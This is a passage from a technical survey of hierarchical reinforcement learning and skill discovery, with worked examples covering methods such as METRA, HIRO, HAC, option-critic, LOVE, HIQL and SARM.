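In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the METRA paper's explanation that the method succeeds because it abandons mutual information. They show that, in practice, METRA enforces its distance limit only on average, and that its training of φ approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information. When they replaced the objective for training φ with a standard contrastive loss, which trains φ to match each movement with its own skill and not with others, Ant explored just as well.

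The policy's reward is different because it omits a term of the bound that discourages exploration. When Zheng and colleagues put the term back into their own simpler method, it failed to discover skills. Without the term, the method performed roughly on par with METRA across six environments. So METRA's explanation may be wrong, but its criticism of earlier methods still holds, because maximising mutual information alone was not enough to produce useful skills. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether either approach scales to environments with many objects and more randomness.

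*UpSkill* (2026) applies the older objective to language models. It uses mutual information to make a model's answers to the same problem more varied, alongside a reward for answers that a program verifies as correct. It links this to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The model could presumably make its answers distinguishable just by starting them with a different phrase for each label, so the reward for correctness is still important.

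### What the skills can be used for

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* which later tasks such skills could serve if training maximised mutual information perfectly. They described a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted. If rewards depend only on the state, the return is proportional to the sum of these shares, each weighted by the reward in that state. The achievable sets of shares form a many-sided shape, and for any such reward at least one of its corners represents an optimal policy.

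Every skill that maximises mutual information is at a corner of the set of achievable state distributions, so every such skill is the best policy for some reward. This guarantee is weak, because even a skill that goes to one cell and stays there is the best policy for a reward given only in that cell.

The number of distinct skills is also limited. At the optimum, all skills are equally far from their average state distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With |S| states, the average distribution has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common distance brings the total to |S| unknowns. Each distinct skill adds one equation, so barring coincidental ties there can be at most |S| distinct skills, however many labels the designer provides. The nine-state graph from the previous section therefore allows at most nine, although there are 524,288 ways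 to assign one move to each state. Some of these are equivalent or never optimal, but in general the skills miss many policies that a later task could need, so the best existing skill will often be suboptimal for that task.

The learned skills are useful as a starting point for a later task. Suppose an adversary chooses the later reward, and the agent is penalised for the return it still loses after adapting and for how far its state distribution moves. The best starting point is then the skills' average state distribution, because maximising mutual information brings that average as close as possible to the state distribution of the policy furthest from it.

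The proof assumes that the agent can directly adjust how often it visits each state. A real agent can only change the parameters of its network, and has to explore to find out what those changes do. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic. So the theory gives a reason to fine-tune the skills on a new task, but it doesn't show how much training that saves.

### Steering towards useful and safe skills

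None of these objectives separates useful differences from harmful ones, so a robot could learn many distinguishable ways to fall over. DIAYN already included a simple way to guide learning toward useful skills, by giving the classifier only the relevant features. When the classifier received only Ant's centre of mass, the skills moved Ant around better and performance on the waypoint task improved.

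More recent methods give people other ways to specify what they want. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains a network on example movements, then uses the resulting space of skills to imitate those movements and find new ones. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to change chosen parts of the state with as few side effects as possible. For example, a skill for moving a cup should not move the plates. An earlier method, DUSDi, did this only with mutual information, while *Focused Skill Discovery* also works with distance-based objectives.

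For physical robots, *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) adds a safety limit. The user writes a cost function that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and the expected discounted sum of costs must stay at or below zero for every skill. If safe states have a cost of exactly zero, any chance of entering an unsafe state breaks the limit, but if their costs are negative, a long safe stretch can offset a short unsafe one.

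People can also guide skill discovery by comparing behaviours instead of writing a rule. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) takes this approach and tests it on simulated robots in a room with hazards to avoid and a room with a box to push. In most environments, the skills matched the preferences with every random seed the researchers used. They also found that making one weight in the objective negative can produce skills that go against human values, so they recommend keeping it positive.

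## Training a subgoal chooser and a skill learner together

DIAYN and METRA train skills first, and a higher-level policy then learns to choose among them. A designer can instead train both levels at once, on the task itself. The upper level, the *manager*, learns which subgoals to set while the lower level, the *worker*, learns to reach them, so the designer doesn't have to pick subgoals by hand or extract them from recorded behaviour. This is difficult because each level learns from the results of the other's behaviour, which keeps changing.

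### Two levels with different rewards

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple version called HIRO. One round goes like this:

1. The manager observes the state s and sets a goal g, the change in state that the worker should bring about.
2. The worker, a goal-conditioned policy, observes the state and the goal and picks an action, which leads to a state s′.
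3. The worker receives the reward r = −‖s + g − s′‖, which is minus its remaining distance from the target.
4. The goal becomes s + g − s′, so the target stays in the same place as the worker moves.
5. After c steps, the manager receives the sum of the task's rewards over those steps and sets a new goal.

Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) on a grid, with a wall to its left, and c is 5. The manager sets position (5, 0) as the subgoal. A perfect worker would go right five times, for rewards of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. An untrained one steps left into the wall, then goes right, right, up and right. It ends at (3, 1), and its rewards are −5, −4, −3, −3.16 and −2.24. The worker gets feedback on every step, even if the task's goal is at (9, 0) and the manager has received no reward yet.

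This arrangement goes back to *feudal reinforcement learning*, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes it as a top manager directing sub-managers, which direct managers of their own, down to the level that acts in the environment. Each higher level works with a coarser description of the state.

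Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to one manager and one worker, both neural networks. The manager's goal is a direction g in a space of learned features. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, the worker maximises the cosine similarity between that direction and its own movement d:

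cos(d, g) = (d · g) / (‖d‖ ‖g‖)

The result is 1 for movement in the requested direction, 0 for movement at right angles to it and −1 for movement the opposite way. If the features were grid positions, moving by (3, 1) when the goal is (5, 0) would score 0.95. So would moving by (0.3, 0.1), because the measure ignores distance.

FeUdal Networks clearly outperformed a strong baseline on Atari and 3D tasks that required memory or long-term credit assignment. HIRO uses the raw state for its goals instead of learned features, so the worker's reward is meaningful from the first step. In a maze for the simulated robot Ant, HIRO's best policies succeeded 99% of the time, while a re-creation of FeUdal Networks never succeeded. But the original FeUdal Networks code was not public, so Nachum, Lee and colleagues based the re-creation on HIRO's code. They also left out one of the original system's four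 main components. The comparison is therefore better evidence against learned goals on these tasks than against the original system.

### Option-critic and its two collapses

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), by Bacon, Harb and Precup, does without subgoals. The designer chooses the number of options, and the agent learns their policies and stopping rules from the task's reward alone. To adjust a stopping rule, it compares the value of continuing with option o in state s with the expected value of choosing again:

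A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

The update makes the option less likely to stop there when A is positive, as *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, and more likely to stop when A is negative.

Options trained this way often shrink to a single step. Suppose continuing to the key is worth 0.50, going to the door is worth 0.40, and the higher-level policy always picks the better option, so the state's value V is 0.50. The door option's advantage is −0.10, which raises its stopping probability, while the key option's advantage is 0, which leaves its stopping probability unchanged. No option can have a positive advantage, so nothing lowers a stopping probability once an estimation error has raised it. Longer options also can't raise the best achievable return above what single actions allow.

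In the opposite collapse, one option runs for the whole episode and the others go unused. All the options train on the same reward, so the likely cause is that whichever is slightly better early on gets chosen more, trains more and increases its advantage. Variational intrinsic control lost most of its skills in much the same way.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues describe both collapses and say that in practice option-critic needs extra terms in its objective to prevent them. One remedy is a *deliberation cost*, a small penalty η each time an option stops, so the agent should switch only if another option's expected return is at least η higher. With η = 0.05, an agent whose current option is worth 0.50 won't switch to one worth 0.52. This discourages one-step options, but it could presumably make the other collapse more likely.

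*Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (Arumugam, Fan and Liu, 2025) instead trains a separate network to detect where an option should stop. The network takes in 20 steps of a trajectory at a time and estimates where one phase of behaviour changes to another. Its training labels come from simple rules, such as marking a sudden change in reward or a spike in the error of the value estimates. The detected change points then help train the options' stopping rules, and each option learns to imitate behaviour from the segments between them before it learns from reward.

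The new method was tested in a four-room grid where the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. With four options, the agent took 36% fewer steps per episode than plain option-critic, and with eight it took 32% fewer. The gap was largest just after the goal moved, at about 65%. In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the new method reached a reward of about 9,500, compared with about 8,500 for option-critic with or without a deliberation cost. It also needed 30% fewer episodes.

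The environments are small, and the labels could be unreliable where rewards are noisy. One term is meant to keep the options different, but the printed formulas add their differences to a loss that training minimises, which would make the options more alike. The code may handle the sign correctly, but it is hard to tell how much this term contributed.

### When the manager's experience goes out of date

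Experience replay causes a problem for the manager. After the attempt above, the manager's record shows that a request for (5, 0) led to (3, 1). Once the worker improves, the same request leads to (5, 0), so the old record is wrong. A manager that keeps replaying it will undervalue a good request. This is an example of *non-stationarity*, in which the results of the manager's choices change over time although the environment stays the same.

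Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, deal with this by replaying the episode as if (3, 1) had been the request. In their method, HAC, every level gets a reward of −1 until it reaches its goal and 0 when it does. The attempt can produce these records for the manager:

| Type of record | Request | Result | Task goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
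| Original, which HAC discards | (5, 0) | (3, 1) | (9, 0) | −1 |
| Request replaced | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (9, 0) | −1 |
| Request and task goal replaced | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| Failed subgoal test | (5, 0) | (3, 1) | (9, 0) | −5 |

The record with the replaced request stays valid because a perfect worker given (3, 1) would also end up there. Replacing the task goal as well gives the manager an example of success before it has reached (9, 0). These replacements extend *hindsight experience replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) to a hierarchy. The worker also replays its five moves with (3, 1) as the target, so the last move earns 0 instead of −1.

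With only these replacements, the manager's training data would contain no failed requests and nothing about a target such as (50, 0), so its network might give that target a high value by mistake. HAC therefore tests a fraction of the requests. During a test, the worker acts without the random noise it normally uses to explore, and if it misses the target, the manager gets a penalty equal to the step limit, here −5.

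HIRO changes the request in a different way. It looks for the goal that would make the *current* worker most likely to repeat the recorded moves. The candidates are the original request, the change that actually occurred and eight random goals near that change. Each candidate gets the score

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is a recorded action and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is what the current worker would do in the same state, with the remaining goal gᵢ. Suppose the worker has learned to move along whichever axis has farther to go, and to move vertically if there is a tie. If the target were (5, 0), it would go right every time. That differs from the recorded moves twice, right instead of left and right instead of up, for a score of −½(4 + 2) = −3. With (3, 1), only the first move differs, and the score is −2. HIRO therefore prefers (3, 1) to the original request, though one of the random candidates might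 score higher still. If the worker hadn't changed at all, the original request would score 0 and stay in the record.

HAC trains the manager as if the worker were already perfect, while HIRO trains it for the worker it has now. It isn't clear which is better. Levy's group found that HAC did much better than HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that HIRO-style relabelling did better than HAC-style relabelling in a U-shaped Ant maze. How much any correction matters also depends on the task. Without its correction, HIRO still did quite well on easier tasks, but it did clearly worse on two where Ant had to move a block.

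### Where the gains come from

On tasks like these, agents with a manager and a worker succeeded where ordinary agents made almost no progress. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out whether the hierarchy made learning easier or improved exploration. They used four tasks, in which Ant had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside, or push a small block to a target with or without a maze.

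The manager's time scale, normally ten steps, set both how many steps each of its training examples covered and how long it kept a goal while collecting experience. They first separated these two roles. Training examples only needed to cover more than one step, and longer spans gave no consistent benefit. Keeping goals for longer during exploration tended to help on three of the four tasks, but this didn't explain the whole advantage over ordinary agents.

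Next, they trained an ordinary agent, which they called a shadow agent, on data that came 30% from HIRO and 70% from its own experience. If a hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO. When its updates added up the rewards from several steps, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. An ordinary agent that used multi-step updates without HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

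Finally, they removed the manager. *Explore & Exploit* has one policy that learns the task and another that learns to reach randomly chosen points. While collecting experience, the agent regularly picks one of the two at random, choosing the task policy 80% of the time. *Switching Ensemble* has five policies that all learn the task, and the agent switches among them at random. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse than HIRO at pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at pushing the obstacle aside. Both methods worked better when the agent kept the same policy for several steps.

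Nachum, Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from exploration, which Jong and colleagues had also found to be a main benefit in small grids. But the 2019 experiments gave every goal-reaching policy its goals as horizontal positions, so the researchers had already decided which features mattered. Explore & Exploit therefore doesn't show that well-chosen goals are unnecessary, only that an agent can do without a learned manager. The study also didn't test whether the skills transfer to other tasks, and it covered only hierarchies in which the manager acts at fixed intervals.

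### Subgoals that the worker cannot reach

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strict Subgoal Execution* that hindsight helps the worker but can mislead the manager. Replay treats each failed subgoal as if the manager had requested the state the worker actually reached, so the manager doesn't learn to avoid subgoals that fail. The manager also ends up needing many short decisions to reach the goal, which makes credit assignment harder. To address the first problem, HAC occasionally tests subgoals and penalizes the manager when they fail, while Strict Subgoal Execution (SSE) records every failure.

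SSE places a grid of landmarks over the map. The manager can choose any point, however distant, and a shortest-path algorithm finds a series of landmarks for the worker to follow. Suppose the manager chooses (5, 0) and the path goes through (2, 0) and (4, 0), but the worker gets only as far as (2, 0). SSE stores one record in which the request for (5, 0) earned nothing and ended the episode, and another in which a request for (2, 0) succeeded and earned whatever reward the agent had collected by then. SSE also ends the real episode after a failed request, so the manager loses any reward it could have earned later in that episode.

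This could make the manager too cautious, so SSE adds a separate exploration policy. It picks the least-visited area a third of the time, and otherwise the final goal or the manager's preferred subgoal. SSE also makes paths through unreliable areas more expensive:

new cost = old cost × max(1, 5ρ)

Here ρ is the share of failures recorded in that area, and 5 is the value used for most tasks. A failure rate of 40% doubles the cost, while a rate below 20% has no effect.

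Hwang's group compared SSE with seven earlier methods on nine tasks and report that it was the most successful overall. They also counted the episodes that SSE and the two strongest competitors needed to reach a 60% success rate:

| Task | SSE | BEAG | NGTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a narrow passage | 432 | 425 | 726 |
| Fetch a key, then reach the goal | 1,658 | Not reached | Not reached |

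In the maze, SSE had no advantage over BEAG, which has no manager. The key task requires an intermediate target, and only SSE solved it reliably. In a harder version with two keys, the trained agent needed three high-level decisions, one for each key and one for the goal. When the researchers replaced SSE's records with ordinary or hindsight records, the agent never learned this task. A manager that learns the right order seems to matter more here than in the 2019 experiments.

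The comparison favours SSE in some ways. Hwang and colleagues tuned it for each task but ran the other methods with their published settings, even on the key-collecting tasks they had designed themselves. The agent also received a reward of 1 for each key it collected in the right order and 5 for reaching the goal, so it didn't have to discover from the final reward alone that the keys mattered.

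### What the worker's distance measure misses

The worker's reward is a proxy for what the manager needs, and straight-line distance can be a poor proxy. In the key-and-door grid, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, the agent starts at (5, 1) and the manager sets the target (7, 1), just across the wall. The distance is 2, but the shortest route, which goes to the key and then through the door, takes 18 moves. If the manager sets a new target every ten steps, the worker gets the most reward by walking into the wall for −2 per step, because going to the key would take it 7.2 away from the target. SSE's path costs partly avoid this problem by averaging straight-line distance with the worker's estimate of travel time.

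An agent can also get closer to a target with many features by matching only some of them. HIRO's target for Ant includes the positions of the robot's body and every joint, and the distance formula gives them all equal weight. The robot can therefore reduce its distance to the target by copying the requested leg positions without walking anywhere.

The worker can also pass the test for reaching a subgoal without achieving the subgoal's purpose. In SSE's two-key task, the second key counts only if the agent already has the first. A worker sent to the second key's location passes with or without the first key, because the test compares only positions. The simulated Ant robot would pass even if it arrived upside down. The state includes the keys, so the manager can learn the right order, but the worker's test still ignores them. A stricter position test doesn't fix this, and performance on long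 tasks fell when Hwang's group required workers to get within 0.1 of each waypoint instead of the usual 0.5.

In the task where Ant must push an obstacle aside, walking straight ahead pushes the block into the only route to the goal. A worker given a subgoal straight ahead can reach it exactly and still make the task harder or impossible to finish. HIRO's manager can learn to avoid such subgoals because they lead to little task reward, and its best policies completed this task 92% of the time. This depends on the task reward being right, because the manager has no other signal for separating useful subgoals from those the worker can reach without helping the task.

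## Cutting recorded behaviour into skill segments

HIRO and similar agents find useful behaviour by trial and error. Recordings of a person or another agent already contain such behaviour, so an agent can learn skills from them before it takes any actions. But a recorded trajectory lists only states and actions, without marking where one skill ends and the next begins.

In a recording of the best route through the key-and-door grid, the sensible cuts come after move 8, at the key, and after move 15, at the doorway. A method has to find those cuts, recognise a walk to a key in another location as the same skill, and train a policy that reproduces the skill from new starting points. These tasks are hard to do one at a time, because a cut is only useful if some policy can reproduce the segments on either side of it.

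### Cutting where something changes

*Change-point detection* looks for moments when the statistics of a recording change. *PRIMT* (2025) uses a common version to pick key moments in robot trajectories. It chooses the cuts that minimise

Σ C(segment) + λ × number of cuts

Here C is usually the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, and a larger penalty λ gives fewer cuts.

Suppose a robot hand moves at speed 4 for four steps as it reaches for a cup, then at speed 2 for four steps as it carries the cup. The average speed is 3, so the total squared error without a cut is 8. A cut at the grasp reduces the error to zero but adds a penalty of λ, so the method cuts there if λ is below 8. In a second recording, the hand moves at speed 4 except when the person steering it hesitates for two steps, giving speeds of 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4. The squared error without cuts is 24. Two cuts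 around the pause reduce it to zero and add a penalty of 2λ, so the method makes them if λ is below 12. Any λ low enough to produce the cut at the grasp therefore also makes the pause a separate segment.

*Constructing Skill Trees for Reinforcement Learning Agents from Demonstration Trajectories* (Konidaris, Kuindersma and colleagues, 2010) ties the cuts more closely to skills by cutting where a different *abstraction*, a small set of state features, becomes appropriate, or where a segment gets too complex for one skill. For example, the method can cut at the key even if the agent's speed never changes, because the walk to the key depends on the key's position and the walk to the door depends on the door's. The method then merges the chains of skills from several recordings into a tree. Each skill has its own goal, so the agent can keep improving it through practice.

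Much recent work uses simpler rules. *Symskill* (2025) cuts robot demonstrations where a velocity crosses a fixed threshold. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) applies a similar rule to people's mouse and keyboard actions, cutting wherever the distance between two consecutive actions exceeds a threshold. Switching from clicking to typing adds 1.41 to the distance, as much as a jump between opposite corners of the screen, although clicking on a field and typing in it is usually one skill. The paper acknowledges that its rule splits skills too often. The rule's accuracy was stable for thresholds between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distances, which put a boundary at roughly every second action.

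A more informative signal is how well a trained policy predicts the next action. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) puts a boundary where the prediction suddenly fails. This works if skills change rarely, the policy is confident within a skill, and the first action of a new skill would be unlikely under the old one. In the key-and-door grid, the agent reverses direction at the key, so the prediction clearly fails there. At the doorway it can keep moving right, so this method could miss the second cut.

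Comparing recordings helps separate real boundaries from accidental ones. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) segments all demonstrations of a task together, and reports that this gives more consistent results than segmenting each one separately. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) also encourages the same segmentation for recordings of the same task.

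### Inferring the skills behind the actions

Finding the boundaries doesn't show which segments are the same skill. According to *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019), some methods merge similar segments afterwards, while the most principled ones infer shared skills and boundaries together. These joint methods treat the active skill as a hidden, or *latent*, variable and look for the skills that make the recorded actions most probable.

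*Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) presents one such method, DDO. *DDCO* (2017) describes DDO as alternating between two steps. The first uses the current options to estimate which one was active at each moment of the recording. The second adjusts the options to make the recorded actions more likely, and each option learns mostly from the moments when it was probably active.

Suppose option A moves right 90% of the time and up 10%, option B does the reverse, and the agent keeps its current option 80% of the time. A was active on the previous step, and the agent now moves up. On this evidence alone, the chance that it has switched to B is 69%. That chance rises to 86% if the next move is also up and falls to 44% if it is right. Later actions can therefore reveal that an odd move was noise, but a rule that compares only neighbouring actions can't do this.

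DDO's options sped up learning for an ordinary Q-learning agent even when the demonstrations weren't optimal. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead summarised each variable-length segment as a code, which a higher-level policy could later select as a skill. An agent with these skills learned from sparse rewards where agents without them struggled. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that CompILE picks a skill's length at random when the skill starts, whereas an option has a chance of stopping on every step.

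A designer can also avoid the boundary problem by giving every segment the same length. In *OPAL* (2020), an encoder turns each short segment into a code, a policy learns to reproduce the segment from the code, and a higher-level policy picks a new code every c steps. Pertsch, Lee and Lim's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020) also learns a *skill prior*, an estimate of which skills are likely to be worth trying, so an agent with many skills has fewer to explore. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes a successor, SkiMo, which predicts the effects of skills and plans with them, much like DADS.

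Cutting at fixed lengths is simple, but the cuts can fall anywhere. With c = 5, the second segment of the 22-move route contains three moves to the key and two towards the door. That segment is less reusable than a complete walk to the key because it works only when the key is three moves away.

### Counting bits

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Options via Compression* that making the recorded actions probable isn't enough to find useful skills. One skill per action can reproduce a recording perfectly, and so can one skill for the whole recording, but neither helps much with a new task. They propose favouring the skills that give the shortest description of the recordings, because keeping the description short requires reusing skills for behaviour that repeats.

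A recording of twelve actions might repeat the same three-action sequence four times. With four possible actions, encoding each one takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Adding a skill for the sequence raises the number of choices to five, so each call takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and storing the skill takes 2 bits per action.

| Description | Bits to store | Bits to call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve single actions | 0 | 24 | 24 |
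| One three-action skill, used four times | 6 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| One skill for the whole recording | 24 | 2.3 | 26.3 |

The three-action skill gives the shortest description, and storage is what makes the whole-recording skill expensive. But Jiang's method, LOVE, minimises only the cost of calling skills:

cost = average number of calls per recording × H(z)

H(z) is the entropy of the choice of skill, so frequent skills get shorter codes. In one test, each recording was a series of six colour patterns, each three frames long. Two colours each made up 40% of the patterns, and a third made up 20%. A recording takes about 6.3 nats to encode with one skill per pattern and about 19 with one skill per frame, so the objective rules out very short skills. However, a separate skill for each of the 729 possible recordings would also take 6.3 nats. LOVE has to exclude that solution by other means, such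 as its limited number of skills and the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) also combines a compression objective with a cap on the number of skills.

Jiang's group tested LOVE on 2,000 demonstrations in a grid world where an agent picks up three objects. Precision is the share of a method's boundaries that are correct, and recall is the share of the true boundaries that it finds:

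| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| DDO, skills of at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| LOVE, skills of at least three steps | 0.90 | 0.94 |

DDO found every boundary by cutting after every action. This was a re-implementation with a different training procedure, so the original might behave differently. When a new task required five objects and rewarded only the full sequence, only LOVE's skills led to high returns. On three-object tasks, DDO with the minimum length did about as well as LOVE despite its poor boundaries, because its skills still moved the agent towards objects. Accurate boundaries seem to matter most when the agent has to combine many skills before it gets any reward.

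The benefit also depends on how much the solutions repeat. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), LOVE's skills reduced the experience an agent needed to about 0.02% of the usual amount in one such grid world. They reduced it only to 64% in the 8-puzzle and 73% in a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, because solutions to both puzzles are harder to compress. The study recorded 100% whenever skills didn't help, so these averages don't reflect any slowdown that skills caused.

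### Subgoals from later in the same recording

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, skip segmentation and use later states from the same recording as subgoals. HIQL first learns a value function V(s, g), which estimates how easily an agent can get from state s to goal g. This needs only recorded states, not actions. The manager then learns to predict the state k steps ahead, and gives each recorded example the weight

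exp(β[V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)])

Examples that made more progress towards the goal therefore count for more. If V is minus the number of steps to the goal and β = 1, a stretch that brings the agent five steps closer counts about 55 times as much as one that brings it one step closer. The worker learns the recorded actions in the same way, but with the state k steps ahead as its goal. HIQL can therefore learn from recordings that include a lot of wandering.

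The manager helps because values for distant goals are noisy. One step in the wrong direction barely changes the distance to a goal 100 steps away, so a small error in the values can hide which direction is better. Park and colleagues analysed an agent on a line, with value errors proportional to the distance to the goal. If the errors are typically 10% of the distance, an ordinary policy picks the wrong direction 44% of the time at 100 steps. With subgoals 10 steps ahead, their formula gives at most 16%. The analysis assumes that errors in different states are independent, which may not hold for a neural network that gives similar values to neighbouring states.

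In a large Ant maze, HIQL succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 51% for a version without a manager. It did equally well when only a quarter of the recordings included actions, but in an even larger maze its success rate fell from 53% to 38% when the other actions were removed. HIQL can also treat lucky outcomes as repeatable. If a door sometimes opens by chance, a recording in which it opened makes the far side look easy to reach, and the manager may choose subgoals there that the worker can't reliably achieve.

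### Skills inside a pretrained model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for skills inside a network that had already learned to imitate. The network is *autoregressive*, meaning it predicts the next action from everything that came before. They trained it on recordings of agents visiting coloured cells in a set order, with no rewards and no labels for the current target.

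One environment was a 7×7 grid with eight colours, which the tasks grouped into four fixed pairs, each pair being one subgoal. The recordings contained three subgoals in a row, while the test task required six. Visiting a wrong colour ended the episode, and the only reward was 1 for completing the whole sequence. In the other environment, the agent controlled Ant's eight joints. The recordings there showed visits to three colours, and the test task required four.

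The researchers first checked whether the base model represented the subgoals. A simple linear classifier could identify the current one from the *residual stream*, the vector of activations that each layer reads and updates. They then used labels to train a matrix U for each subgoal, which changed the activations e halfway through the network:

e ← e + Ue

Turning on these matrices in the right order solved the longer tasks with a high success rate, without retraining the base model. The base model could therefore already carry out each subgoal and only needed a way to select them.

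Next, the researchers dropped the labels and trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to produce the matrices from a short code z. On each step it proposes a new code z̃, and a gate w between 0 and 1 determines how much of it to use:

zₜ = wₜz̃ₜ + (1 − wₜ)zₜ₋₁

A gate near 0 continues the current skill, and a gate near 1 starts a new one. The metacontroller learns to improve the base model's predictions of recorded actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in the codes. It receives the whole recording during training, so a code can depend on where the agent goes next. The gate stayed near 0 within each subgoal and rose to 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoal, although no term in the objective directly penalised switching.

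In the last stage, *internal RL*, a policy that takes only the past as input replaces the part that uses the future. The policy picks a code, the base model acts under it until the gate opens, and the policy picks another. This is a set of options, where the code selects the option and the gate is its stopping rule.

The base model completed a test task only about once in a million attempts when it chose actions one at a time. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models, therefore had almost no successes to learn from. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, but GRPO and the other methods compared with it, including CompILE, did not learn the tasks within a million episodes.

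The training tasks help explain the difference. The grid test requires five changes of subgoal, none of which occurs in the recordings, so an imitator is very unlikely to make them. An agent that could achieve each of the four subgoals perfectly but chose among them at random would find the right sequence of six once in 4,096 attempts on average.

The method depends on when the gate opens and on training the base model and metacontroller separately. With the gate always open, the agent started with a high success rate but didn't improve, presumably because it had too many decisions to credit for each reward. When the base model and metacontroller were trained together, the gate usually opened only once, at the start, so the whole recording became one skill and internal RL almost never succeeded.

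Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because their setup is so controlled. The recordings contain only clean, reusable subgoals, and the metacontroller's training favours making each skill independent of the previous one, which suits a test with many new pairings. They suggest trying the method on reasoning in language models, where it is much less clear what the skills would be.

### Stages marked by people

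People can also mark the boundaries themselves. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SARM* for robots folding T-shirts. They wrote a list of stages, and annotators marked each stage's first and last frames in overhead video. They labelled 200 demonstrations in fine detail and 500 coarsely, and discarded any with a serious mistake or a missing stage.

The labels let the team compare demonstrations of different lengths. Suppose flattening takes 60% of the time on average, folding 30% and putting the shirt away 10%. Halfway through folding, progress is always 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, however long the flattening took. When they scored progress by elapsed time alone, a flattened shirt could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

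A model trained on these labels estimated progress in 200 hours of unlabelled demonstrations, and the robot's policy then imitated the parts that made progress more strongly than the rest. Each policy had 12 attempts per task:

| Training method | Fold a flat shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all demonstrations equally | 1 | 0 |
| Imitate only those under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
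| Weight by a progress model without stages | 6 | 3 |
| Weight by SARM | 10 | 8 |

The gap between the last two rows best measures what the stage labels added. It is smaller than the gap from the first row, and uncertain because each row covers only 12 attempts.

SARM needs new labels for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks and cover over 90% of the time in 100 tasks. Removing the stage estimator raised the error in predicted progress from 0.020 to 0.034. The full system, which also trained the robot on its own attempts, improved success from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard. Because these gains come from both the additional training and the stages, they don't show how much the stages contributed. People had to label about 100 of the robot's attempts,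 once.

*RoboLongR* (2026) automates more of the labelling. It takes stage names such as "reach", "grasp" and "lift" from a template for each type of task, and uses contact and the movement of the gripper and objects to set the boundaries between stages.

### Pauses, cameras and habits

Physical signals can also produce bad segments. *NOD-TAMP* (2023) cuts at changes in contact, but some of its demonstrations contained repeated grasps and accidental touches, and the resulting bad segments had to be filtered out by hand.

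A change of camera or lighting can also cause problems for methods that work from images, because it can alter the whole picture while the robot continues the same skill. SARM tested a mild version of this by randomly changing the brightness of each frame. Its model then correctly classified 32 of 36 robot attempts as successes, partial successes or failures, down from 35. That is fairly robust, but switching to another camera would change the images far more.

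Even perfect boundaries don't show which parts of a demonstration are necessary. If everyone taps the table before grasping a cup, the tap is as regular as the grasp, so a compression objective favours storing both as one skill. Jiang and colleagues warn that skills can overfit to unhelpful behaviour in this way. Too little variety in the recordings also favours rigid skills. In the twelve-action example, three identical recordings take 33.9 bits to encode with the three-action skill but only 31.0 with one skill for the whole routine.

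People can build similar habits into the labels. SARM discards demonstrations with a missing stage, so it would discard one in which the shirt landed flat and needed no flattening. If every recording in the key-and-door grid has a locked door, an agent may learn to fetch the key even when the door is open. HIQL's weighting can favour the shorter route only if some recordings contain it.

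## Task structure written by people

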